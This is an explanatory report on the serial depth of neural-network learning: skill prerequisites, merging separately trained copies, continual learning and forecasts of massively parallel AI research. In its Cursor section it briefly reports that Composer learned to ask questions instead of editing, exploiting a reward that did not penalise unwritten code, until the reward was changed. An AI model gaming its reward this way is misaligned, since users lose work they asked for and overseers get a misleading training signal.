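Developers can reduce such delays by giving rare material more weight. When Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2, they gave extra weight to the tokens it predicted badly. This reduced the loss faster than ordinary training. It worked best when they stopped the extra weighting after 2,000 of the 10,000 steps, perhaps because some text is unpredictable and training on it is wasted effort.

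The delay in the three-parity experiment might also have come from difficulty rather than prerequisites, since a four-bit parity is harder than a two-bit one and has a smaller gradient at first. To check, the researchers replaced the original four-bit parity with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard and appeared just as often. The network took much longer to learn this version, so it had evidently been using the two-bit answers, which together determine the parity of the original four bits.

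The two-bit parities are a prerequisite for the four-bit one only in the sense that they make it much easier to learn. The network could also learn a four-bit parity without them, though much later.

### Ten skills in the Domino model

How long would a network take to learn ten skills? In what Ziming Liu and colleagues call the Resource model, skills compete for a limited capacity to learn. If uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, and pᵢ is how common the skill is, then

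duᵢ/dt = −η × pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ + N₀)

where η is the network's overall rate of learning and N₀ represents wasted effort. If nothing is wasted, the skills' shares add up to one, so the network always learns at the same total rate. One skill takes a time t₀ = 1/η, and ten independent skills take 10t₀. If some skills are far more common than others, the network learns them one at a time, which is the Domino model. If all ten are equally common, it learns them together and finishes them all at 10t₀.

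A single network can learn a chain of ten skills in 10t₀, the same time it needs for ten unrelated skills, if it spends no effort on skills it can't learn yet.

The difference appears when developers give each skill its own part of the network. The model's rate of learning is proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a module with a tenth of the weights takes √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the full network to learn a skill. Ten modules working at the same time would learn ten independent skills in about 3.2t₀. The table extends this calculation to chains and to larger networks.

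| Set-up | Ten independent skills | Chain of ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all ten | 10 t₀ | 10 t₀ |
| The same network divided into ten modules | 3.2 t₀ | 32 t₀ |
| Ten full-size networks, one per skill | 1 t₀ | 10 t₀ |
| One network with 100 times as many weights | 1 t₀ | 1 t₀ |

Modules make a chain slower because nine of them are idle at any time. Extra weights speed up both cases, but the last row probably overstates the speedup. It assumes that every weight still moves by the same amount in each step, so a network with 100 times as many weights takes steps ten times as large. In the model, raising the small network's learning rate would have the same effect, but real training breaks down if the steps get too large. The wider network still learns the ten skills in order, but spends less time on each.

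Ziming Liu and colleagues tested whether modules help a network that has to square two numbers, one of which is zero 99% of the time. In almost all of 100 runs, the ordinary network took at least twice as long to learn the rarer task as the common one. When they split the network into two separate halves, most runs learned both tasks in about the same time. They point out that splitting a network this way requires knowing how to divide a task into skills, which nobody knows how to do for language.

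These results make it hard to infer from a single training run which skills are prerequisites for others. A network that learns ten skills in sequence may be learning ten unrelated skills, which ten networks could have learned at the same time.

### Staircase functions

Theorists have worked out when simple parts make a complicated whole learnable. If the bits are written as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, a parity becomes a product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three relevant inputs hidden among d inputs:

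h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Linear methods, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features, need at least on the order of d³ examples for either function. A neural network can learn h₂ with far fewer. In h₂, z₁ alone is correlated with the answer, so the network can find it easily. Once it has z₁, the term z₁z₂ lets it find z₂, and the last term then lets it find z₃. In h₁, no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the answer, so the network can't find the inputs one at a time.

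A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be arranged so that each adds at most one new input. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ lacks the property because z₃z₄ adds two new inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that when the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs, a very wide two-layer network can learn almost all functions with the property and no functions without it. A network may still be able to learn functions without the property from more examples.

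The theorem is about the amount of data, and functions that meet its condition can differ in how many stages a network must learn in sequence. With z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, the network could find all four inputs at the same time and then learn the product, taking two stages. With z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, it would have to find the inputs one at a time, taking four stages.

Adding irrelevant inputs need not lengthen the chain. In one setting that Abbe and colleagues analyse, the batch size and the total number of examples both grow in proportion to d, so the number of gradient steps stays the same. Extra processors could then handle all of the additional work.

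A network can also learn the simple parts of a task from separate examples. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to compute the parity of 16 bits, divided into four groups of four. They trained some networks only on this task and others on both this task and the parity of each group, with a fifth of the examples for each of the five tasks.

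| Training data | Networks that learned the 16-bit parity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The 16-bit task and its four parts | 27 of 40 | Usually under 200 million |
| The 16-bit task only | 0 of 40 | 2 billion |

The successful networks had usually seen at most 40 million examples of the 16-bit task itself and taken no more than about 20,000 gradient steps. The others failed with 50 times as many examples and a million steps. Adding the four parts gave the network more skills to learn in order but greatly reduced the serial time, because a long chain of easy steps can be faster than one very hard step.

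Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. For instance, developers can train a self-driving car without first training it on a broad collection of text.

### Measuring which skills help each other

With real text, nobody knows in advance what the parts are. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tried to measure which skills help a model learn others. They defined a skill as something a model gets better at by training on a particular set of examples. To test whether skill A helps with skill B, they trained one copy of a model on B alone and another on an equal mixture of A and B, for the same number of steps. If the second copy did better on B, they drew an arrow from A to B.

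This method requires a separate training run for every skill and every pair of skills. For larger sets, the researchers instead trained a model briefly on each skill and checked whether its loss fell on the others. The resulting graphs depended heavily on the data and on how the researchers divided it into skills. Arrows joined 97% of the possible pairs when they sorted a set of instructions by type, but only 4% when they sorted legal texts by source.

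One of their tests was a logic puzzle with five variables. The puzzle gives the value of one variable and defines each of the others as equal to, or the opposite of, the one before it. Skill 3 is finding the value of the third variable in the chain. A model with 125 million weights learned skill 3 in 36% fewer steps when trained on skills 1, 2 and 3 together than on skill 3 alone.

Chen and colleagues then wrote a program, also called Skill-It, that adjusts the mixture during training. It gives more weight to skills the model has not yet mastered and to skills that help the model learn them. With it, the model learned skill 3 in 38% fewer steps than by training on skill 3 alone, so most of the gain came from including the simpler skills rather than adjusting the mixture.

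They also compared ways of learning all five skills in 6,000 steps. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| Choice of examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from data with few easy examples | 62.9% |
| Skills introduced in turn, easiest first | 66.6% |
| Skills introduced in turn, hardest first | 82.8% |
| Equal mixture of all skills throughout | 98.5% |
| Skill-It | 99.4% |

Skill-It's large advantage over random selection comes mostly from the random data being unbalanced, since an equal mixture did almost as well. Skill-It still learned faster, and halfway through training it was at least 9.9 points ahead of every other method. But introducing the skills one at a time worked much worse than training the model on all of them at once.

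The gain on ordinary text is harder to see. Chen and colleagues continued training a model with 3 billion weights and report that it scored higher after 1 billion tokens of their mixture (64.4%) than after 3 billion tokens of an equal mixture of sources (64.3%). But the equal mixture had already produced a score of 64.2% after 1 billion tokens, so this is weak evidence of a threefold saving.

### When the logical order does not match

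In the logic puzzle, Chen and colleagues found that practice on skill 2 helped with skill 4, but practice on skill 3 made almost no difference, even though finding the fourth variable requires the value of the third.

In another puzzle, the second and third variables both depended on the first, and the fourth depended on the second. Skills 2 and 3 helped each other, though neither logically requires the other. Adding skill 2 to the training mixture did not speed up skill 4, which took 2,700 steps with skill 2 and 2,100 without it. If half the examples in the mixture were of skill 4, the model needed fewer examples of that skill but more time. Training on one skill can therefore reduce the data needed to learn another without reducing the serial time.

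A model learned to find the last digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the tens. Children, by contrast, learn to find the last digit first.

These results weaken arguments from human curricula, such as Byrnes's example of learning multiplication before cohomology. Some ideas in a subject logically depend on others, but a network may learn them in a different order. The results also make it harder to apply the work-depth bound, which assumes a fixed graph without loops. If two skills each make the other easier, neither has to come first, and it's unclear how to count them in a chain.

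### How the data changes the chain

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that the time a network takes to learn a skill depends on two things:

time ∝ difficulty given what the network already knows / share of examples that need the skill

For example, computing x⁸ directly may be hard, but a network that has learned to square numbers can easily compute it by squaring x three times.

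Suppose a basic skill has difficulty 1, and an advanced skill has difficulty 4 without the basic one and 1 with it. If the two skills are equally common, learning the basic skill takes 1 unit of time and learning the advanced skill directly takes 4, so the network learns the basic skill first. If the advanced skill is five times as common, learning it directly takes 0.8 units, so the network learns it first.

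Minniti and colleagues observed such a switch in a task with two levels of skills. When examples of the advanced skills were 1.1 times as common as examples of the basic ones, the networks learned the basic skills first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the advanced skills first. So the same set of skills can form a deep chain or a flat one, depending on the data. The study used only three networks with different random starting values, but the result suggests that developers could sometimes shorten a chain by supplying more examples of the final skill. This may fail if the final skill is too hard to learn directly, as with the 16-bit parity.

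Network design also matters. In the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the 16-bit parity, compared with 19 with one hidden layer, and the deeper networks learned it much faster. A likely reason is that one layer can compute the parity of each group and the next can combine the four answers. Further tests suggested that the deeper networks' larger number of weights did not explain the difference.

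Developers can also add a stage of training before the main one. *Logic Before Language* (2026) studies models that train on formal material, such as logical derivations, before ordinary text, and reports that the derivations help them acquire skills. It plots accuracy against the number of language tokens, which leaves out the time spent on the derivations. The extra stage would therefore shorten serial time only if it saved more time in language training than it took.

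### The order of skills in language models

A smooth loss curve hides most of the order in which a network learns skills. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 separate two-bit parities and found that it learned each one suddenly, at a different time. The drop in the average loss was about 23 times as wide as the drop for a typical single task. To see the order in a language model, researchers have to test individual skills at many points in training.

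Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, measured when skills appeared in ten language models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, they tested about 20 versions saved during the first trillion tokens of training and noted when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

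The models learned the tasks in similar orders. They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally the harder composite tasks. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The agreement was much weaker when Emmy Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

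In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three they learned it before both. Those three all involved giving the first letter of a word, so they may reflect something odd about that test.

This is decent evidence that language models tend to learn parts before wholes, but it doesn't show that they need to. The saved versions were tens of billions of tokens apart, so a model could learn a part and then a whole between two tests, or the reverse, and the result would count as a tie. Some of the order also follows from the tests, because a model that gets "running" wrong will get "RUNNING" wrong too. There was also no control, like the one in the three-parity experiment, to separate the effect of dependence from that of difficulty.

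The models also seem to need time to learn how to combine skills. Emmy Liu and colleagues predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that had similar representations inside the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks, the average error rose for every model. For one model with 7 billion weights, it rose from 7 to 21 percentage points.

None of these studies measures the longest chain of prerequisites in a large language model, and we found no other study that does. Their composite tasks combine only a few operations, so they couldn't reveal a long chain. Minniti and colleagues conjecture that the skills behind language probably form a deep hierarchy, from recognising noun phrases up to specialised abilities such as debugging a program.

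Ziming Liu and colleagues can calculate a learning curve from a known graph of skills, but they describe inferring the graph from learning curves as extremely challenging. Testing every pair of skills, as Chen and colleagues did for small sets, would take 4,186 training runs for the 91 tasks in the language-model study. Pairwise tests might also fail to show that a skill becomes easy only after a model has learned several others. A researcher could instead remove one skill's examples from the training data and see which other skills the model learns less well, but this is hard with ordinary text because almost every page uses many skills at once.

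Even a complete graph of skill prerequisites would show only how many skills are in the longest chain. To convert that number into serial time, researchers would also need to know the minimum number of gradient steps each skill takes once the network has learned its prerequisites.

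## Copies that train separately and merge what they learned

Ten networks can learn ten independent skills in the time one network takes to learn one, but each network then has only one skill. To get a single system with all ten skills, developers have to combine the networks, which can lose some of what each one learned. Byrnes asked how large that loss is in his parallel-experiences question, and experiments on language models now partly answer it.

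### Four things that copies can share

Copies of a model can pool raw data, gradients, weights or written notes.

| What copies share | What they preserve | Main drawback | How often they must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Everything the copies recorded | The system still has to train on it | At any time, until the data gets stale |
| Gradients | The exact effect of each batch on the shared weights | Heavy traffic between chips | After every step |
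| Weights | Most of what each copy learned over many steps | The copies' changes can interfere | Every few dozen or few hundred steps |
| Written notes | Whatever words or code can express | Every copy has to read them again in each session | At any time |

Copies that average gradients after every step have to exchange a lot of data, which is hard if they are in different data centres. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model with 10 billion weights. Sharing gradients at every step takes a connection of about 105 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half of the time. If the copies train alone for 100 steps and then merge their weights, 1.4 gigabits a second is enough.

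### How DiLoCo merges copies

The method that Charles and colleagues tested comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. Each round starts with k identical copies of a model, all with weights w. Every copy takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without hearing from the others, and ends up with new weights wᵢ. The program then averages the changes:

Δ = [(w₁ − w) + (w₂ − w) + … + (wₖ − w)] / k

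Adding Δ to w would simply give the average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo instead passes Δ to a second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, which also remembers the changes from earlier rounds. In its basic form, it calculates

m = β × (previous m) + Δ

new w = w + η × m

where β sets how long the memory lasts and η sets the size of the step. If the copies move in the same direction round after round, the changes build up. If the direction varies, they largely cancel. DiLoCo uses a refinement of this rule called Nesterov momentum. All the copies then restart from the new w.

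In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues made eight copies of a model with 150 million weights that had already trained for 24,000 steps, then trained them for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The results are in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Text used | Time taken | Perplexity |
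|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| One copy with batches eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies that merge every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy with eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The eight copies achieved 80% of the improvement that a single copy got from eight times as many steps, in an eighth of the time. The larger batch achieved 62%.

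This is fairly close to the test Byrnes had in mind, because the copies trained on text about different topics. Dividing the text at random instead gave about the same result (15.08). So copies that trained on different topics could merge without much harm, but they didn't learn quite as much as one copy that trained on the same amount of text in sequence.

Adding more copies soon stopped helping. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 copies and 14.96 with 64. The single copy with the long run reached a better 14.72, even though the 64 copies together read eight times as much text. At least with these settings, 64 copies were less than eight times as fast as one at reaching that perplexity.

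### The cost of splitting a run among copies

In the 2023 experiment, adding copies increased the total amount of text. Charles and colleagues instead fixed the amount of text for each model size and divided it among one, two, four or eight copies, which merged every 30 steps. The table gives the loss for some of their models. In ordinary training, the chips share gradients after every step and use no outer optimiser.

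| Weights | Ordinary training | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

Charles and colleagues emphasise that two copies did better than ordinary training for the larger models. But one copy with the outer optimiser did at least as well as two, so the gain must come from the optimiser and not from training the copies separately. Compared with that single copy, splitting the run among four copies raised the loss by 2.1% for the smallest model and only 0.5% for the largest, so larger models seem to merge better.

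Closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of computation. For the model with 2.4 billion weights, the loss was 1.5% higher with eight copies than with one. According to the study's power law, closing that gap would take a model about 16% larger, trained on proportionally more text, which requires about 35% more computation.

In return, splitting the run reduces the number of sequential steps, because the best total batch size grows with the number of copies. A formula fitted to all the tuned models implies that each doubling of copies cuts the steps by about a fifth, so eight copies need about half as many steps as one. Nobody has tested anything close to a thousand copies, but if the trend continued that far, they would need about a tenth as many steps as one copy. Their loss would be 8% higher, which would take about five times the computation to make up.

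The copies can train alone for a long time between merges. Douillard and colleagues found that merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Merging after every step gave the worst results, but among the longer intervals, loss rose with the length of the interval, and it rose less for larger models. A smaller test in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) gave mixed results. With two copies, perplexity was 34.1 for ordinary training, 35.4 with merging every 128 steps and 36.4 with merging every 512. With four copies, merging every 128 steps did slightly better than ordinary training.

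Intervals this long would make it easier to pool the experience of Steinhardt's million copies. If the copies formed eight groups, each group would produce 3.75 billion tokens an hour, enough for about 220 steps with batches of 17 million tokens. The groups could merge once an hour and stay within the range of intervals that Douillard and colleagues tested. The copies within each group would still have to share gradients, but every 16 seconds instead of every two.

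### Why copies that drift apart merge badly

Two copies of a network can each learn the right answer in different weights, and averaging those weights can then give a wrong answer. For example, suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, that both start at 1, and its output is a × b. After a little training, one copy has raised a to 1.1 and the other has raised b to 1.1, so each outputs 1.1. Averaging makes both weights 1.05, and the output is 1.1025, almost the same. If the copies train for longer, one may end with a = 4 and b = 1 and the other with a = 1 and b = 4, so that each gives the correct output of 4. Averaging then makes both weights 2.5, and the output is 6.25.

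In *DistP*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) make the same point for real networks. If a copy's weights change by a small amount δ, a layer's activity changes by roughly J × δ, where J is a table of how sensitive that activity is to each weight at the starting weights. All the copies start from the same weights, so they have the same J, and averaging their weight changes also averages the effects. The formula leaves out a remainder, which is small while the copies stay close together, but longer intervals between merges can let them drift further apart.

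Averaging can also shrink the changes the copies made. If two copies make changes of equal size in unrelated directions, the average is only 71% as long as either change, and with eight copies it is 35% as long. This may explain why Charles and colleagues found that the outer optimiser's best step size was larger with longer intervals between merges, and also with more copies. They found the result surprising, as one might expect smaller steps to work better when copies have drifted further apart.

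*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team that includes Douillard and Charles, therefore averages the length and direction of the changes separately. The team found that this improved results when there were more copies. The new system also merges the model in 24 parts, one at each step, and doesn't wait for slow or broken-down copies. With eight copies, it matched ordinary training on standard tests for models with up to 9 billion weights. A 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training. However, test scores may not reveal loss differences of the size Charles and colleagues measured.

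To measure how much time extra copies save, the team also trained a model with four copies and increased the number to sixteen for half of the computation. With perfect efficiency, this would take 62.5% as long as using four copies throughout. The run took 62%, and the model's test scores hardly changed. Ordinary training with the same additional chips took 80%, partly because the chips had to wait for one another.

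### The SKILL experiment

Interference disappears if each copy stores what it learned in a separate part of the system. In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) gave AI agents 102 image-sorting tasks, such as naming flowers and recognising types of room. USC Viterbi, their engineering school, reported that learning time fell by a factor of 101.5 when 102 agents each learned one task and then shared it.

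Every agent started with the same large network, trained on ordinary photographs, and never changed its weights. For each task, an agent trained only a new final layer and, in some versions, a set of small adjustments to the rest of the network. It then sent these to all the other agents, along with a summary or a few samples of its images. This took less than 2 megabytes per task. When an agent received a new picture, it used the summaries or samples to guess which task the picture belonged to and loaded the matching layer.

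Learning another task couldn't damage the layers an agent already had, but it made guessing the right task harder. After 102 tasks, the agents picked the right task 85% to 87% of the time, and their overall accuracy was 67% to 72%, depending on the version.

Ge and colleagues calculated the speedup rather than timing it. They counted arithmetic operations, treated each byte sent as equal to 1,000 operations, and divided the training work equally among the agents. But the tasks differ in size, and if each agent learns one task, the group has to wait for the longest. If that task took five times as long as the average, 102 agents would be about 20 times as fast as one.

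SKILL also doesn't test what happens when tasks have prerequisites. No task required the result of another, and before timing began, all the agents already had the most important prerequisite, a network that could process images. In terms of the work-depth bounds, the longest chain was a single task, so a nearly perfect speedup was possible.

Ge and colleagues separately tested whether earlier learning helps with later learning. When a new task combined classes that agents had already learned, agents starting from the old layers reached the best accuracy in one or two passes through the data, while those starting from random weights took up to 30. When the new classes were only similar to old ones, such as vans after sport utility vehicles, reusing the old layers cut the number of passes from four to three. It also helped when data was scarce, raising accuracy at recognising indoor scenes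 from 52% to 71% with three pictures per class. An agent can therefore save work by waiting for another's results, but the wait may take longer than learning the task from scratch.

### Whether notes can replace learning

Most language models stop learning when developers release them. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains, a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up stored text, and its weights stay the same. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old knowledge.

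Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that AI systems can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can carry only written notes from one session to the next. He imagines a music school where a beginner tries the saxophone once, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads her notes, tries once and adds to them. Patel thinks that no set of notes, however many students contribute, would let a beginner play well at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to build up in one player's brain.

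He had used the same example in 2025, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to it in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model can read up to millions of tokens of notes at once, look up far more when needed, and write its own tools. Its users can also send in the same student, in the same state, as often as they like. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

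Mowshowitz's robot is a good answer for any skill that can be written as a program, because every copy can run the program immediately and nothing is lost in passing it on. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that nobody knows how to write down. Neither writer measures how much of an ordinary job falls into each group.

Space for notes is also limited. Several companies' models can now read one to two million tokens at a time. At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, one copy would write enough to fill a two-million-token space in less than three days. If a million copies shared that space equally, each could contribute two tokens. Copies can store more notes elsewhere and search them, but they have to know what to look for.

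Mowshowitz believes today's language models could transform the economy even without continual learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to eventually behave as if they learned continually. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, agreed with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, but thought reinforcement learning could work much as it does in people. He thought AI systems are worse than people mainly at judging their own work and at learning a lot from each example, and that they are improving at both.

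The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old knowledge. Developers can mix old material in with the new, or freeze the model and add a small set of trainable weights, as SKILL does. Transformer reports that adding weights works for small updates but not for large new skills. Google's Nested Learning gives a model some parts that learn quickly and others that learn slowly. Its test models had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design probably just made them forget a little less.

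Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that researchers would find a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026. In an essay written after June, Patel still treats it as a future development. He also notes that pooling what different users' versions have learned may be harder than updating one version for one user. Companies have a strong reason to try pooling, because separate versions are expensive to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 makes full use of its chips only when more than 2,400 conversations run on the same weights at once. A person with a private version might need over 100 times as much computation for the same answers.

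### A model that learns from its users every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already retrains released models on what their users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes a model that suggests the next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained it on which suggestions users accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often, according to Jain.

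In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

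Here the copies share raw data. Thousands of them can work for different users at the same time, but what a user teaches one copy doesn't reach the other copies' weights until the next release. If a skill takes 100 lessons, and a copy can learn each one from users only once its weights contain the one before, then learning the skill takes at least 100 releases, however many copies there are.

| Time between releases | Releases in a year | Shortest time for 100 lessons in a chain |
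|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,752 | 21 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 100 days |
| 1 week | 52 | 1.9 years |
| 3 months | 4 | 25 years |

Ten times as many users would give Cursor more feedback for each release and could shorten the time spent collecting it, but they wouldn't shorten training or testing. Notes can avoid some of the delay because a copy can read another's note as soon as it is written. If all 100 lessons fitted into notes and each took an hour to learn, learning them one after another would take about four days.

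Frequent releases don't guarantee fast learning, since the model may learn very little from each one. In a comparison among Composer 1.5 users, the model's code stayed in place 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many releases this took. Cursor attributes the larger improvement in Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods.

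Even so, Cursor's cycle of less than a day is already shorter than those in some forecasts, though it serves a single product whose users quickly show whether they are satisfied. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described its path to continual learning as extra training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work.

The tests in each cycle help protect users from bad lessons, which spread to every copy as easily as good ones. At one point Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Skipping the tests would shorten the cycle but would let such mistakes reach users sooner.

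Cursor can work this fast because most users react to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and receive user feedback only every few hours or less often. That feedback would be more informative because users would judge finished work. But Cursor, like other developers who train on long tasks, would then have to choose between updating more slowly, using older data, and scoring work before it is finished.

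## Many AI researchers working at once

Research is a kind of collective learning, in which researchers use each other's experimental results to decide what to try next. If AI systems come to do all AI research, a company could run thousands or millions of them at once, and they could share their findings as code, data and notes. How much faster AI would improve depends on how many experiments have to wait for results from other experiments.

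### The parallelisation exponent

Forecasts usually borrow a rule from economics:

rate of progress ∝ N^λ

The rate of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers working at the same time and λ is the parallelisation exponent. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists generally expect a lower value because parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 126 times as fast.

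Doubling the speed of AI researchers helps more than doubling their number. When λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress 1.6 times as fast. If the same researchers work twice as fast, they can run the same experiments in the same order in half the time, so the rate of progress doubles whatever λ is, but only if the computers that run the experiments can keep up.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a company that has fully automated AI research but gets no more chips. They combine thinking and computing as

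research input = (thinking)^α × (computing)^(1 − α)

and set α to 0.5. With a fixed amount of computing, doubling every researcher's speed raises the rate of progress only by a factor of √2, or 1.4. The table applies their formula to larger numbers of researchers.

| Change | Speedup if computing doesn't limit research | Speedup with a fixed amount of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many researchers, λ = 0.4 | 16 | 4 |
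| 1,000 times as many researchers, λ = 0.6 | 63 | 8 |
| 1,000 times as many researchers, λ = 0.7 | 126 | 11 |
| 1,000 times as many researchers, λ = 1 | 1,000 | 32 |
| The same researchers, twice as fast | 2 | 1.4 |

In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. With λ = 0.6, having more researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, which multiply to about 15. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speedups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

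The evidence for any particular λ is weak. Davidson used 0.7 in an earlier model of AI progress and 0.6 in this one. He and Houlden link to a meta-analysis of the stepping-on-toes effect, but say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the parameter's value.

One difficulty is that steady growth cannot reveal λ. Suppose that improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so that

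growth rate of software ∝ N^λ / S^β

where S is the level of software and β measures how quickly the difficulty rises. If N and S both grow at steady rates, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so the historical record reveals only the ratio λ/β. In computer vision, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. This fits λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5, but λ = 0.35 with β = 0.25 fits equally well. A sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 126 times in the first case and 11 times in the second.

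The ratio is still useful, because it helps determine whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a doubling of software is worth twice as many researchers. This multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), while the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if

r = λα/β > 1

Their median for r is 1.2. They start from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 and make several adjustments, one of which doubles the estimate and another of which nearly halves it. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. If λ were twice as high and r stayed the same, each would take about 7% less.

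They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. In one of their illustrations, six years of progress turn 30,000 AI researchers into 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. The forecast therefore depends on whether the last few million researchers added would still do useful work.

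### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

Any λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ = 0.7, about 5.5 million times as many researchers would do a year's research in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, he gives the example of a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

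He therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can absorb at once. In symbols, his rule is

effective research input = min(R, P)

where R is the raw input of researchers and equipment, and P is what he calls parallelization technology. This is anything that helps people to divide up research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise P for the factory, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents does the same for some computing projects.

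The limit resembles the maximum speedup W/D in the lesson example, but it can rise. Trammell accepts that engineers with better tools, including better robots, might rebuild the factory much faster. He also thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, forecasters can learn little from past growth about where the limit lies, because research has seldom reached it.

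In AI research, he expects the limit to have two main causes. The first is that experiments have serial depth because training runs do, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. The second is that researchers have to coordinate their thinking. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their work.

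Trying every possible setting of a network's weights at once is not feasible. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

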